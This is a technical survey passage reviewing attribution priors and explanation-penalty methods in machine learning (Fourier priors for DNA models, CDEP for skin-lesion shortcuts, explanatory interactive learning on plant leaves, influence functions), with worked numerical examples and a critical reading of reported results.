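*SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (Saadallah, 2025) applies a sparsity prior to LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. The penalty is the entropy of each example's SHAP scores after scaling them to add up to 1. For the patterns above, it would be 1.10 for (2, 2, 2), 0.87 for (4, 1, 1) and 0 for (6, 0, 0). A second penalty discourages differences in SHAP scores between examples.

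On five classification datasets, two of them medical, average entropy fell from 1.83 to 1.65 and AUC rose slightly, from 0.959 to 0.964. Stability between examples got slightly worse, from 0.865 to 0.860, even though one of the penalties targeted it. The evidence that the model relies on fewer features comes from the same SHAP scores that the penalty used.

A language model can also supply the prior. Vukadin, Šilić and Delač (2025), in *Large Language Models as Attribution Regularizers for Efficient Model Training*, gave language models a description of the task and asked them to score every feature from −10 to 10. They averaged five sets of scores into a list $s$ and trained a small model with a penalty on the mean squared difference between

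$$\frac{\nabla_x f(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert}$$

Dividing by the length leaves only the relative sizes and signs of the scores. Tests of the method covered ten datasets, more than half of them medical, with training sets of only 1, 5 or 10 "shots". Models with the penalty had the best AUC, or tied for it, in 28 of the 30 experiments.

One of the small models was logistic regression, where the gap between attribution and reliance disappears. Its input gradient always points in the direction of its weights, so the penalty sets the relative weights directly. The results for predicting the return of breast cancer suggest how much the scores contributed, in this case those from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash:

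| AUC (%) | 1 shot | 5 shots | 10 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 55.1 | 58.4 | 61.6 |
| With the penalty | 73.9 | 74.7 | 74.2 |

The penalized model did almost as well with one shot as with ten, so nearly all of its accuracy on this task must have come from the language model's scores. The training examples mattered more on other tasks. When the task was to predict whether a bank's client would open a deposit, AUC rose from 76.2 per cent with one shot to 86.0 per cent with ten.

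*Adaptive-CaRe* (Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2026) also derives the prior from the data, but with a different method. A causal discovery algorithm uses statistical independence tests to select features that may cause the outcome or share a hidden cause with it. The training loss then penalizes the input times the gradient for every other feature, so the algorithm's selection works like the masks that people drew for earlier methods.

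The features in their synthetic test were two causes of an illness, a symptom of it, a shortcut and pure noise. The shortcut predicted the illness in the training data but was random in the test data. With the penalty, SHAP scores moved from the shortcut and the symptom to the two causes. The F1 score on the training data fell from 0.99 to 0.89, which suggests that the network had actually stopped using some of the evidence. But F1 on the test data was 0.81 with or without the penalty.

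Much of this happened because the mask covered both the symptom and the shortcut, so the penalty reduced reliance on a useful feature along with a harmful one. The mask included the symptom because a symptom does not cause the illness, but the symptom was just as informative in the test data as in training. A cut-off on the symptom alone would have classified about 98 per cent of the test cases correctly.

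Bhasker and colleagues found a similar conflict when they predicted high blood pressure from 100 simulated patient records. With a penalty weight of 1, the network gave the highest SHAP scores to the two true causes, the heart's output and the resistance of the blood vessels, but its F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.70 for a network with conventional regularization. Lowering the weight to 0.01 raised F1 to 0.67, but features merely correlated with blood pressure again ranked highest.

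## DNA sequence models: penalizing high-frequency attributions

Biologists often train a network on DNA mainly to read its attributions. Transcription factors are proteins that regulate genes by binding to DNA, and each recognizes a motif, a pattern of typically 6 to 20 bases. Experiments show roughly where on the genome a factor binds, but not which bases attract it. A network trained to predict binding from the sequence may have learned the motif, so biologists use its attributions to score every base and look for patterns that recur among the high scores.

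When attribution scores are noisy, two networks trained from different random starts can highlight different bases in the same sequence, and a biologist can't tell which bases matter. Predictive accuracy doesn't help to choose between the networks. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022), in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, trained networks on artificial sequences with planted motifs and kept the 327 with an AUC of at least 0.97. Among these, test performance did not correlate with how clearly the attributions stood out at the planted motifs. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, explain that training for accuracy doesn't require a smooth function, so a network can fit noise in ways that leave its predictions accurate but make its gradients erratic.

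In *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors*, Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) designed an attribution prior for this problem. Like the priors on images and gene expression, it describes a pattern in the attributions without specifying which features matter. It assumes that important bases come in runs at least as long as a motif, so attributions that jump up and down from one base to the next are probably noise.

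### Penalizing short bursts

The penalty starts from the size of the input gradient at each position, slightly smoothed. A Fourier transform then expresses these scores as a sum of waves. Let $m_i$ be the magnitude of the wave that repeats $i$ times along the sequence, and let $\hat m_i$ be its share of the total. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_p = 1 - \sum_i w_i\,\hat m_i, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i \le T \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{1+(i-T)^s} & i > T \end{cases}$$

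The penalty does not apply to waves up to the cutoff $T$. Tseng and colleagues set the cutoff by assuming that no motif is shorter than 6 or 7 bases. On a sequence of 1,000 bases, a wave that repeats every 7 bases has $i \approx 143$. With their value of $s = 0.2$, the weight drops to one half just above the cutoff, then falls slowly to 0.28 a hundred steps higher.

A sequence of 16 bases, with the cutoff at $T = 2$ and no smoothing, shows the effect. The attributions add up to 12 in every row except the last. The final column gives the total variation penalty that Erion and colleagues used for images.

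| Attributions (zero elsewhere) | Share of magnitude up to the cutoff | Fourier penalty | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 on adjacent bases | 83% | 0.09 | 6 |
| 2 on each of six adjacent bases | 61% | 0.22 | 4 |
| 12 on one base | 25% | 0.42 | 24 |
| 4 on each of three bases, 5 and 6 positions apart | 6% | 0.51 | 24 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 twice, starting 8 bases apart | 93% | 0.04 | 12 |

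A motif whose importance rises and falls gradually consists mostly of low frequencies, while a spike on one base contains every frequency equally. Sharp edges also add high frequencies, so the flat block has a higher Fourier penalty than the rounded one. Both penalties favour runs over spikes, but a second motif doubles the total variation, so that penalty discourages a network from using many motifs. A second motif doesn't raise the Fourier penalty, which depends only on each frequency's share of the total. For the same reason, a network can't lower the Fourier penalty by shrinking all its attributions.

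### Effects on accuracy

Tseng and colleagues used four datasets. Three recorded the binding of transcription factors: SPI1 in four cell types, GATA2 in three, and Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2 together in mouse embryonic stem cells. The fourth recorded which stretches of DNA are open to proteins in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. On each dataset they trained two kinds of network. Binary networks read 1,000 bases and predict whether the experimental signal has a peak at the centre of the sequence. Profile networks read 1,346 bases and predict the signal at every base. They set the penalty weight using Ross and colleagues' rule, which is to keep the penalty and the prediction loss on a similar scale.

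The Fourier penalty raised the test accuracy of the binary networks by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, based on the best of 30 random starts with and without it. Accuracy for GATA2, for example, rose from 85.5 to 86.2 per cent. L2 regularization, the standard penalty on large weights, improved predictions for SPI1 by more than the Fourier penalty did. Reviewers for NeurIPS (2020), which published the work, objected that nobody had tried adding the Fourier penalty to a network that already had ordinary regularization. The accuracy results therefore show only that the Fourier penalty is better than no regularization.

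The attributions provide stronger evidence for the Fourier penalty. One test ranks the bases by attribution and measures how well the ranking picks out those inside an experimental binding peak, with 1 being a perfect score. On SPI1, the score was 0.595 without a penalty, 0.616 with the Fourier penalty and 0.585 with L2. The attributions were also more spread out with L2 than with the Fourier penalty. Their entropy was 8.91 with L2, equivalent to an even spread over about 480 of the 1,000 bases, and 7.89 with the Fourier penalty, equivalent to about 240 bases.

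In *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, however, Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021) found that well-tuned conventional regularization could give both accurate predictions and good attributions on artificial DNA sequences, where they knew the right answer. The poor result for L2 on SPI1 may therefore depend on the data or the strength of the regularization.

Erion and colleagues' smoothness and sparsity priors matched the Fourier penalty's peak score on SPI1, at 0.616 and 0.619, but only with weights that made the predictions significantly worse. With weights tuned for prediction, their peak scores fell to 0.601 and 0.597, and their validation losses were 0.268 and 0.269, compared with 0.262 for the untuned Fourier penalty. This fits the example above, in which the total variation penalty grows with every additional motif.

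### Stability and agreement with experiments

Tseng and colleagues tested whether networks trained from different random starts produced similar attributions for the same test sequences. The penalty raised the similarity score by 21 to 63 per cent for binary networks and by 6 to 22 per cent for profile networks. It also made the attributions of networks trained on 1 per cent of the data more similar to those of networks trained on all of it. This similarity score rose from 31 to 121 for the K562 profile networks.

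Stable attributions are necessary for finding motifs but don't prove that the motifs are right, since a penalty could push every network towards the same wrong pattern. The measurements below therefore give the share of total attribution that falls on bases where a motif is known or expected to be.

| Network and reference | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SPI1, binary, planted motifs in simulated DNA | 0.218 | 0.659 |
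| Nanog/Oct4/Sox2, binary, high-resolution binding sites | 0.806 | 0.830 |
| Nanog/Oct4/Sox2, profile, high-resolution binding sites | 0.689 | 0.787 |
| K562, binary, footprints | 0.272 | 0.281 |
| K562, profile, footprints | 0.236 | 0.298 |

The binding sites come from a separate, more precise experiment, and the footprints are places where a bound protein appears to have shielded the DNA. The gain was largest on simulated DNA, where the right answer is known. In real DNA the benefit was clearest for Nanog, where a program that groups recurring high-scoring stretches into motifs found two known Nanog motifs in the penalized profile network but neither in the unpenalized one.

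When Tseng and colleagues ranked individual bases instead of adding up their attributions, the penalty slightly lowered two of the binary overlap scores, from 0.235 to 0.229 for K562 footprints and from 0.674 to 0.669 for Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2 peaks. They argue that the penalized networks were highlighting the motifs of other proteins, which lie outside the peaks but still help to predict the label, and they did find such motifs there. But if a higher overlap counts as success and a lower one is attributed to useful secondary motifs, overlap alone can't show whether the penalty worked.

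### Which measures are independent of the penalty

The penalty acts on input gradients, but all the attributions in these tests come from DeepSHAP, which compares a sequence with shuffled copies of itself. The DeepSHAP attributions are therefore better evidence than the penalized gradients would be. But DeepSHAP also passes scores backwards through the network, so it isn't fully independent of the input gradients.

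A network reads each DNA base as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for the other three. In real DNA, the four numbers can never all rise together, but the gradient can include a component in that direction. Suppose the gradients for A, C, G and T at some position are 5, 3, 3 and 1, and the base is an A. Its attribution score is 5, yet replacing it with a C would lower the output by only about 2. In *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) remove the shared component after training by subtracting the mean of the four gradients. In this example the mean is 3, so the corrected gradients are 2, 0, 0 and −2.

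A network could lower a penalty on uncorrected gradients by changing only the shared component, which would clean up the gradients without altering any prediction on real DNA. The shared component should mostly cancel in DeepSHAP, because both the sequence and its shuffled copies are real DNA. The improvement in DeepSHAP scores therefore suggests that the penalty changed more than the shared component.

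The high-resolution binding sites and footprints are independent in another sense, since they come from different experiments or methods than the training labels. If the attributions match them, the network is less likely to be just reproducing quirks of one experiment. But comparing attributions with binding sites still measures plausibility, using experimental results instead of a human rationale. Of these measures, only held-out accuracy evaluates the network's output, and it doesn't show which bases the output depends on.

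An experiment on GC content, the proportion of bases that are G or C, has the same limitation. Regulatory DNA tends to have a different GC content from its surroundings, so a network can use it as a shortcut. Tseng and colleagues simulated sequences in which the background GC content was up to 4 percentage points higher in the positive examples. As the shortcut became more informative, the unpenalized network's attributions distinguished G and C from A and T more strongly, while the penalized network's attributions mostly did not. Changing the background of a test sequence and recording the prediction would have directly tested whether the networks relied on GC content.

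Nagai and colleagues describe tests of this kind for motifs. Removing a motif from a sequence shows whether the network's prediction depends on it, and inserting it into many random sequences shows whether it is enough by itself. If the penalty strengthens reliance on motifs, both edits should change the penalized network's output more than the unpenalized network's.

### Real signals that look like noise

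A single base can have a real effect of its own, but the penalty treats that effect as noise. In the 16-base example, the penalty is 0.42 for an isolated base and 0.09 for a rounded motif. The network can still use an isolated base if that improves its predictions enough. But Tseng and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 1 in the binary networks, whose prediction loss on SPI1 was only about 0.26, so a difference of 0.33 in the penalty could outweigh a modest gain in accuracy. This matters most for predicting the effects of mutations, which often change one base.

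The penalty could suppress short motifs in the same way. Reviewers for NeurIPS suggested that the method might have trouble with RNA-binding proteins, whose motifs are often shorter and less well defined. GATA factors provide a partial test because their motif is about six bases long, close to the cutoff. The penalty improved accuracy for GATA2, so it doesn't seem to have suppressed the motif. A designer who expected shorter motifs could raise the cutoff, but this would let more noise through.

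Attribution scores can also differ sharply between neighbouring bases within a motif. If one base in a binding site fits the protein poorly, changing it would increase binding, so it gets a negative score between positive ones. Taking the absolute value of the gradient and smoothing it slightly prevents these differences from being treated as a high-frequency pattern.

A smaller problem is that the Fourier transform treats the sequence as a loop, so high attributions at the two ends count as neighbours, which can distort the penalty. The reviewers also pointed out that the training code applied the penalty only to positive examples, so the method needs labels that identify positive examples even when the network predicts a continuous signal.

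### Other ways to get reliable motifs

Later work has mostly tried to stabilize the network without constraining its attributions. In *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*, Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues (2026) train ten networks from different random starts, then train a new one to predict the average and spread of their outputs. Random quirks of the ten networks tend to cancel in the average. Networks trained this way gave more consistent attributions across random starts than ordinary ones, under both DeepSHAP and input gradients. They also predicted better. In one experiment on fruit fly DNA, they did about as well with a quarter of the data as ordinary networks did with all of it. The extra computation comes from training the ten networks first, not from second derivatives.

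Another option is to change the training data. *EvoAug* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2023) trains models on sequences altered in ways that imitate evolution, to improve both generalization and attributions.

Tseng, first author on the Fourier prior paper, later moved away from attributions. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) calls importance scores unstable and unreliable, and instead presents a network whose motifs can be read from its weights. The filters in its first layer scan the sequence, and a penalty discourages two filters from responding to the same stretch of DNA, so that each learns a different motif. The network computes its predictions from the filters' outputs, so the motifs are part of the computation rather than a separate estimate of it. On simulated and real datasets, the network generally missed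 fewer relevant motifs than methods that group high-scoring bases.

When the shortcut is known, researchers can model it explicitly. The enzymes used to find open DNA prefer to cut at certain sequences, and *ChromBPNet* (2025) reports that attributions showed early networks had learned these preferences. It therefore trains a separate network to capture the enzyme's bias, which leaves the main network to explain the rest of the signal. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) used this design for 1,015 networks, five for each of 203 cell types. Researchers used attributions to diagnose the problem, and could also use them to check the remedy because training had not penalized them.

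Some training methods still use attributions. *AttnGen* (2026) adapts saliency-guided training to DNA. Saliency-guided training masks low-scoring features and trains the model to keep its prediction similar. AttnGen scores features with attention weights instead of gradients to avoid the extra backward passes.

Recent evaluations make the older overlap results harder to interpret. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, applied five attribution methods to three DNA networks and found an average rank correlation below 0.4 for every pair of methods. For two of the five transcription factors tested, the highest-scoring region rarely overlapped the known binding site with any method. A gain measured with DeepSHAP alone might therefore not appear with another method.

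Some overlap also occurs by chance. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) calculates that the overlap expected from an uninformative attribution varies 3.6-fold across 268 factors, depending on the length of the motif and of the input. This variation largely cancels out within each row of the table above, because the Fourier experiments compare networks with and without the penalty on the same sequences. But comparing 0.787 for Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2 with 0.298 for K562 doesn't show which network found its motifs more reliably.

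Nagai and colleagues think the most promising way to improve models is to use experiments that edit DNA and measure the result. From these data, the network can learn the effect of changing a motif or a single base, so the designer doesn't have to assume that isolated effects are noise. But dense editing is still feasible at only a few places in the genome, and further training on those places can make the network worse elsewhere.

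## Skin lesions with coloured patches: penalizing contextual decomposition scores

Input gradients describe how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, but many shortcuts in photographs are whole objects that are either present or absent. In the skin-lesion photographs of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), for example, about half of the benign lesions appear with a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. A classifier can therefore learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign, and it might then miss a cancer in a patient wearing a patch.

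Ordinary test results would not reveal this mistake. Suppose a rule ranks every photograph with a patch as benign and gives all the others the same score. The half of the benign lesions with patches would rank below every malignant one, and the other half would tie with them, giving an AUC of 0.75. On photographs without patches, the same rule would have an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing.

Rieger and colleagues designed contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), a penalty that scores the whole patch as one group of pixels. To avoid drawing the masks by hand, they used an algorithm to divide each photograph into regions of similar colour, then kept the regions whose average colour was far from the typical skin tone of white patients. These colour thresholds could mark healthy skin as a patch in patients with darker skin.

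### Splitting each activation

Contextual decomposition divides every activation in a network into a part $\beta$ due to a chosen group of features and a remainder $\gamma$. The forward pass carries both parts from layer to layer, and they always add up to the ordinary activation. At the last layer, $\beta$ is the group's score for each class.

Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, give the rules for common layers. In a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, the weights act on each part separately, which gives $u = W\beta_{i-1}$ for the group and $v = W\gamma_{i-1}$ for the remainder. The bias then divides between the two in proportion to their size:

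$$\beta_i = u + \frac{|u|}{|u|+|v|}\,b, \qquad \gamma_i = v + \frac{|v|}{|u|+|v|}\,b$$

At a ReLU, the group gets whatever the unit would output from the group's part alone, and the remainder gets the difference:

$$\beta_i = \mathrm{relu}(\beta_{i-1}), \qquad \gamma_i = \mathrm{relu}(\beta_{i-1}+\gamma_{i-1}) - \mathrm{relu}(\beta_{i-1})$$

Suppose a patch contributes 4 to a unit, the rest of the photograph contributes −2, and the bias is −3.

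| Step | Patch ($\beta$) | Rest ($\gamma$) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted inputs | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| After adding the bias | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| After the ReLU | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The patch gets two-thirds of the bias because its contribution is twice as large. Its final score is 2, although the unit's output is 0.

This score does not measure how much the unit's output depends on the patch. Without the patch, the unit's input would be −5 and its output would still be 0, so the patch makes no difference here. A group can also score 0 when removing it would change the output. If the designer had chosen the rest of the photograph as the group, its part would enter the ReLU as −3 and its score would be 0. But without the rest of the photograph, the unit's input would be 4 − 3 = 1, and its output would rise from 0 to 1.

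Contextual decomposition can still identify influential features accurately, at least in small networks. Singh and colleagues simulated 500 datasets in which a single frequency in the input determined the label, and trained a network on each. They checked whether each attribution method gave that frequency the highest score. The error rate was 0.4 per cent for contextual decomposition, 4.0 per cent for SHAP and 4.2 per cent for integrated gradients. These networks had no attribution penalty, so the test does not show how reliable the scores are once training has minimized them.

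### Penalizing groups and interactions

CDEP adds the difference between each group's score and a target to the ordinary cross-entropy:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_i\sum_c -y_{ic}\log f_\theta(x_i)_c \;+\; \lambda\sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S}\big\rVert_1$$

Here $i$ indexes the examples, $c$ the classes and $S$ the groups the designer has chosen, and $t_{i,S}$ is the target score. For the lesions, $S$ is the patch and the target is 0. The penalty sums absolute differences over the classes, so opposite effects on two classes can't cancel as they could in Ross and colleagues' penalty. Effects within the patch can still cancel, because all its pixels share one score for each class.

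A designer can also penalize an interaction, which is the score of a combined group minus the scores of its parts. Suppose a ReLU unit with no bias detects positive sentiment, and "good" contributes 2 to its input while "not" contributes −3. Alone, "good" scores 2 and "not" scores 0. Together, their contributions sum to −1 and they score 0, so the interaction is 0 − 2 − 0 = −2. The unit is inactive when both words are present, so the input gradient through it is zero for each word, and a designer could not use that gradient to specify how the words should combine.

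The penalty needs no second derivative because $\beta$ comes from a forward pass. One ordinary backward pass then gives the penalty's gradient with respect to each weight. The penalty can also adjust parameters that a gradient penalty may leave unchanged. In the patch example, the patch's score is $4 + \tfrac{2}{3}b$, so lowering the bias $b$ by 1 lowers the score by $\tfrac{2}{3}$. Etmann showed that a penalty on the input gradient of a logit gives the biases of a ReLU network no gradient, and such a penalty would have no effect on this inactive unit. Adjusting inactive units could be useful if they become active on other photographs.

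### What the lesion results imply

Rieger and colleagues started with a VGG-16 network that already had pretrained weights, and trained only its final layers. The penalty could therefore change how those layers used the features of a patch, but not the features themselves. They measured AUC on test photographs without patches:

| Training | AUC without patches |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.87 |
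| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 |
| CDEP | 0.89 |
| Ordinary loss, patched photographs left out | 0.88 |

The last row is the most useful comparison for judging CDEP. Leaving out every photograph with a patch removes the shortcut from the training data, along with about half of the benign lesions. This still raised AUC by 0.01, half of CDEP's gain, without using attributions. The designer also only needs to know which photographs contain a patch, not where the patch is.

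The other 0.01 may come from the extra benign lesions that CDEP could learn from. But the figures are rounded to two decimals, so the true difference between 0.88 and 0.89 could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 0.02. On this measure, CDEP's practical benefit is that a designer can keep photographs they would otherwise have to discard, which matters more when data are scarce or when nearly every example contains the shortcut.

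None of these figures directly measures reliance on the patch. A network could treat every patch as strong evidence of a benign lesion and still rank the photographs without patches well. The dangerous case is a malignant lesion with a patch, and the collection has none. Someone could test this case by pasting patches onto photographs of malignant lesions and recording how far the predicted risk falls. CDEP might have a larger advantage on that test, because a network that has never seen a patch in training could respond to one unpredictably.

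Rieger and colleagues published heat maps in which the patches lost their importance after training with CDEP, while the maps for other photographs hardly changed. The maps also showed that networks trained with and without CDEP had both learned to use rulers as a shortcut. Doctors often place a ruler beside a lesion they believe is cancerous, and in a rough count some kind of measuring tool appeared in 13 per cent of the malignant photographs and 5 per cent of the benign ones. The loss did not discourage this shortcut because the masks covered only the patches.

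The AUC of 0.75 for input gradients is harder to interpret. Reliance on patches can't explain it, since the unpenalized network was free to rely on them and reached 0.87. Rieger and colleagues had to train with small batches because of memory limits, which may have hurt the network regardless of the penalty. They report trying penalty weights from 0.1 to 10,000 on every task. If that search included the input-gradient penalty, the weakest setting should have come close to the unpenalized result, so the training conditions are a likelier cause than the choice of attribution. The gap between 0.75 and 0.89 is therefore poor evidence that contextual decomposition is the better attribution to penalize.

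### Coloured digits, criminal records and film reviews

The ColorMNIST experiment makes the most use of group scores. Each digit has its own colour in the training images, and the colours are inverted in the test images, so a network that learns the colours will do worse than chance on the test images. A mask can't isolate the colour, because the same pixels also make up the digit's shape. Rieger and colleagues instead penalized the contributions of single pixels, which have a colour but no shape, and did not penalize those of larger groups.

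| Training | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.2 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.2 |
| Expected-gradients penalty | 10.0 |
| CDEP | 31.0 |

These averages over 30 runs come from Singh and colleagues. The project's code page, *deep explanation penalization*, gives a smaller improvement, from 0.5 to 25.1 per cent. Both results show that the network's behaviour changed, because the colours now indicate the wrong digit and only the shape can help. But networks can classify ordinary MNIST digits with well over 90 per cent accuracy, so CDEP only partly shifted the network from colour to shape. With the expected gradients penalty, the network scored exactly what it would if it gave every image the same label. The penalty may have stopped the network from using colour without getting it to use anything else.

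Rieger and colleagues also tried CDEP on COMPAS, a dataset used to study predictions of reoffending. They trained a very small network on data from about 6,200 defendants and aimed for parity between Black and white defendants, the two largest groups. Penalizing the score for race can't guarantee parity, because other inputs, such as the number of previous felonies, may be correlated with race.

For text, they added shortcuts to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. One version had the word "text" in every positive sentence and "video" in every negative one. In another, "a" appeared only in positive sentences and "the" only in negative ones, which affected 27 per cent of the data. The last version did the same with "she" and "he", which affected about 2 per cent. The network was an LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time. The test sentences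 did not contain the shortcuts.

| Shortcut | Accuracy, ordinary loss (%) | Accuracy, CDEP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "text" and "video" | 56.6 | 75.4 |
| "a" and "the" | 57.8 | 68.2 |
| "she" and "he" | 64.2 | 78.0 |

The accuracy for pronouns covers only test sentences that contain one. It rose by almost 14 percentage points even though the shortcut was rare, so the penalty can work when a shortcut doesn't appear in most of the training data. Because the shortcut fails on the test sentences, these gains are evidence that the network relies less on the planted words. Deleting "text" and "video" from the training data would restore the original sentences exactly, but the published comparison includes only the unpenalized network, so it doesn't show that the penalty is the best remedy.

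### The dispute with expected gradients

The lesion results do not include expected gradients, which Rieger and colleagues had judged too slow to run. Erion and colleagues replied that the reported differences in speed came from errors in re-implementing their method. The supplements to the two papers support part of this reply.

In an early version of the CDEP supplement, Rieger and colleagues wrote that expected gradients are slow because the method's inventors, Erion and colleagues, recommended 200 samples for each example. Erion and colleagues used 200 samples to score finished models in benchmarks, but only one when training on images. The later version of the supplement omits the explanation.

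However, Erion and colleagues don't identify a specific mistake in the code and suggest only that the number of samples may have been too high. Their stronger evidence is the test on the full VGG-16, which removes the reason for leaving expected gradients out. In that test, CDEP lost the advantage of frozen layers and was the slowest method. It could also fit at most four photographs in a batch on their graphics card, while both gradient methods could fit more.

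Singh and colleagues, two of whom had worked on CDEP, still wrote in 2021 that the method is often orders of magnitude faster than gradient methods. They give frozen early layers as one reason. When the whole network is trained, neither Rieger and colleagues' own timings on Decoy MNIST nor Erion and colleagues' measurements support a speedup that large.

Expected gradients are also easier to apply than contextual decomposition. They work with any network that standard software can differentiate, whereas contextual decomposition needs a rule for every type of layer and, according to the code page, will require a custom function for some networks.

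The dispute settled very little about accuracy. Erion and colleagues call the published comparisons inconclusive, since CDEP did better on the coloured digits and both gradient penalties did better on Decoy MNIST. CDEP also did less well in the later comparison by Heo and colleagues. When Erion and colleagues revisited the skin lesion task, they measured time and memory but not AUC, so they did not test whether expected gradients could match CDEP's AUC of 0.89.

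## Plant leaves photographed in the laboratory: relevance maps and influence functions

Rieger and colleagues knew about the coloured patches before they trained their networks, but experts often discover a shortcut only after training, by looking at heat maps. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe such a case involving Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet.

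The researchers cut small discs from the leaves of healthy and infected plants, laid them on nutrient agar jelly, and photographed each disc on five consecutive days. Of the 2,410 images, 1,906 came from infected plants, and about half of the infected samples had no visible spots. The hyperspectral camera recorded many wavelengths, including infrared ones. The researchers also extracted ordinary colour images from the same recordings.

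A convolutional network trained on the hyperspectral images reached a balanced accuracy of 99 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The result seemed too high for such a difficult task, and Grad-CAM heat maps suggested that the network was relying on the agar to identify infected samples. The high scores were on the leaf in healthy samples but on the agar in infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements of reflected light confirmed that the agar under infected leaves differed from that under healthy ones.

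### Two ways to correct a network

Schramowski and colleagues call their procedure explanatory interactive learning. It repeats four steps:

1. The program selects an example, and the network predicts its label.
2. An attribution method produces a heat map for the prediction.
3. A person checks both. If the label is wrong, she corrects it. If the label is right but the heat map highlights something irrelevant, she marks that region.
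4. The program adds the correction to the training data and trains the network again.

An attribution penalty can use the marked region as a mask during training. For the leaves, Schramowski and colleagues applied Ross and colleagues' penalty to the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM also uses, instead of the gradient at the pixels.

The alternative is to add counterexamples, which are copies of the image that keep its label but have different content in the marked region. The program can fill the region with random values or with the same region from another image of that class. This method needs no gradients, so it works with any kind of model. But filling the region from an image of the same class can't correct a shortcut that the whole class shares, since the agar from one infected leaf would replace the agar from another.

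In a linear model, the two corrections have similar effects. Training on a horse photograph with and without its source tag favours a model that gives both copies the same score, which requires a weight of zero on the tag. In a deep network, only counterexamples train the model on the full change from one version of the region to another.

Schramowski and colleagues compared the corrections on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, after adding the same kind of squares as in Decoy MNIST. Test accuracy was 48 per cent without a correction, 82 per cent with one counterexample per image and 85 per cent with three. Penalising input gradients also gave 85 per cent.

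### Replacing the agar

For the leaves, the researchers used only the penalty and simulated the interaction. A plant physiologist studied the first network's heat maps and decided that the background was always irrelevant. The researchers then masked everything outside the leaf in every image and trained a new network. They chose the penalty weight by inspecting the new network's heat maps, so the maps' focus on the leaf is weak evidence.

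A better test used the same uniform background for every test image, so that the model could no longer infer the label from the agar. The figures are balanced accuracies in per cent.

| Test images | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 95 |
| Background set to the average background | 81 | 87 |
| Background set to the average of whole images | 50 | 82 |

The penalized network did better on both kinds of edited image in this behavioural test, but its score was still 8 to 13 points lower than on the original images. Either it still relied partly on the agar, or the artificial backgrounds interfered with its predictions.

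The unpenalized network reached 81 per cent accuracy with identical backgrounds, so almost all of that accuracy must have come from the leaf. Yet the heat maps for infected samples had shown the network ignoring the spots. The maps correctly showed that the agar mattered, but they understated how well the network could classify samples without it.

The correction worked less well on the ordinary colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 1,000, and the heat maps still highlighted some of the background at every weight. Much of the evidence that the corrected hyperspectral network used lies outside the visible range, so a network given only visible colours has less other evidence to use when it stops using the agar.

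They also penalized input gradients on the source tags in PASCAL VOC 2007. Test accuracy fell from 78 to 73 per cent. Their evidence that the classifier stopped using the tags consists of heat maps of input gradients, the same quantity they penalized in training.

In a survey, 106 people watched a simulated model improve from 50 to 100 per cent accuracy. Their trust grew if they saw no explanations, or explanations that settled on the right rule. If the explanations settled on a wrong rule, trust did not grow significantly, even when every prediction was correct. A penalty that corrected the heat maps without correcting the model could therefore lead people to trust the model more than they should.

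### Penalizing influence functions

Researchers have since tried other corrections on the same leaves, including Heo and colleagues' training on perturbed images and a penalty based on influence functions. An influence function estimates how the trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more, whereas an input gradient is computed with the trained model held fixed. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the idea from statistics.

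If example $z$ gets an extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the average training loss $L$, the best weights $\hat\theta$ change at the rate

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss.

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and fits the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with the loss $(\theta - x)^2/2$. The best value is their mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. Adding weight $\varepsilon$ to the 6 raises $\theta$ at the rate $-(3-6) = 3$. Removing the 6 means setting $\varepsilon = -1/3$, so the estimated change is −1 and the estimated new value is 2, but the true mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The estimate is off because it extrapolates from the effect of a tiny change in weight, and removing a third of the data is a large change.

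Deep networks add further problems because the derivation of influence functions assumes a convex loss with a single minimum. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined why influence estimates are poor at predicting the effect of removing an example and retraining. They found that they could address most of the assumptions, but the parameters of the original and altered training runs drift apart, so the estimates lose their predictive power as training continues.

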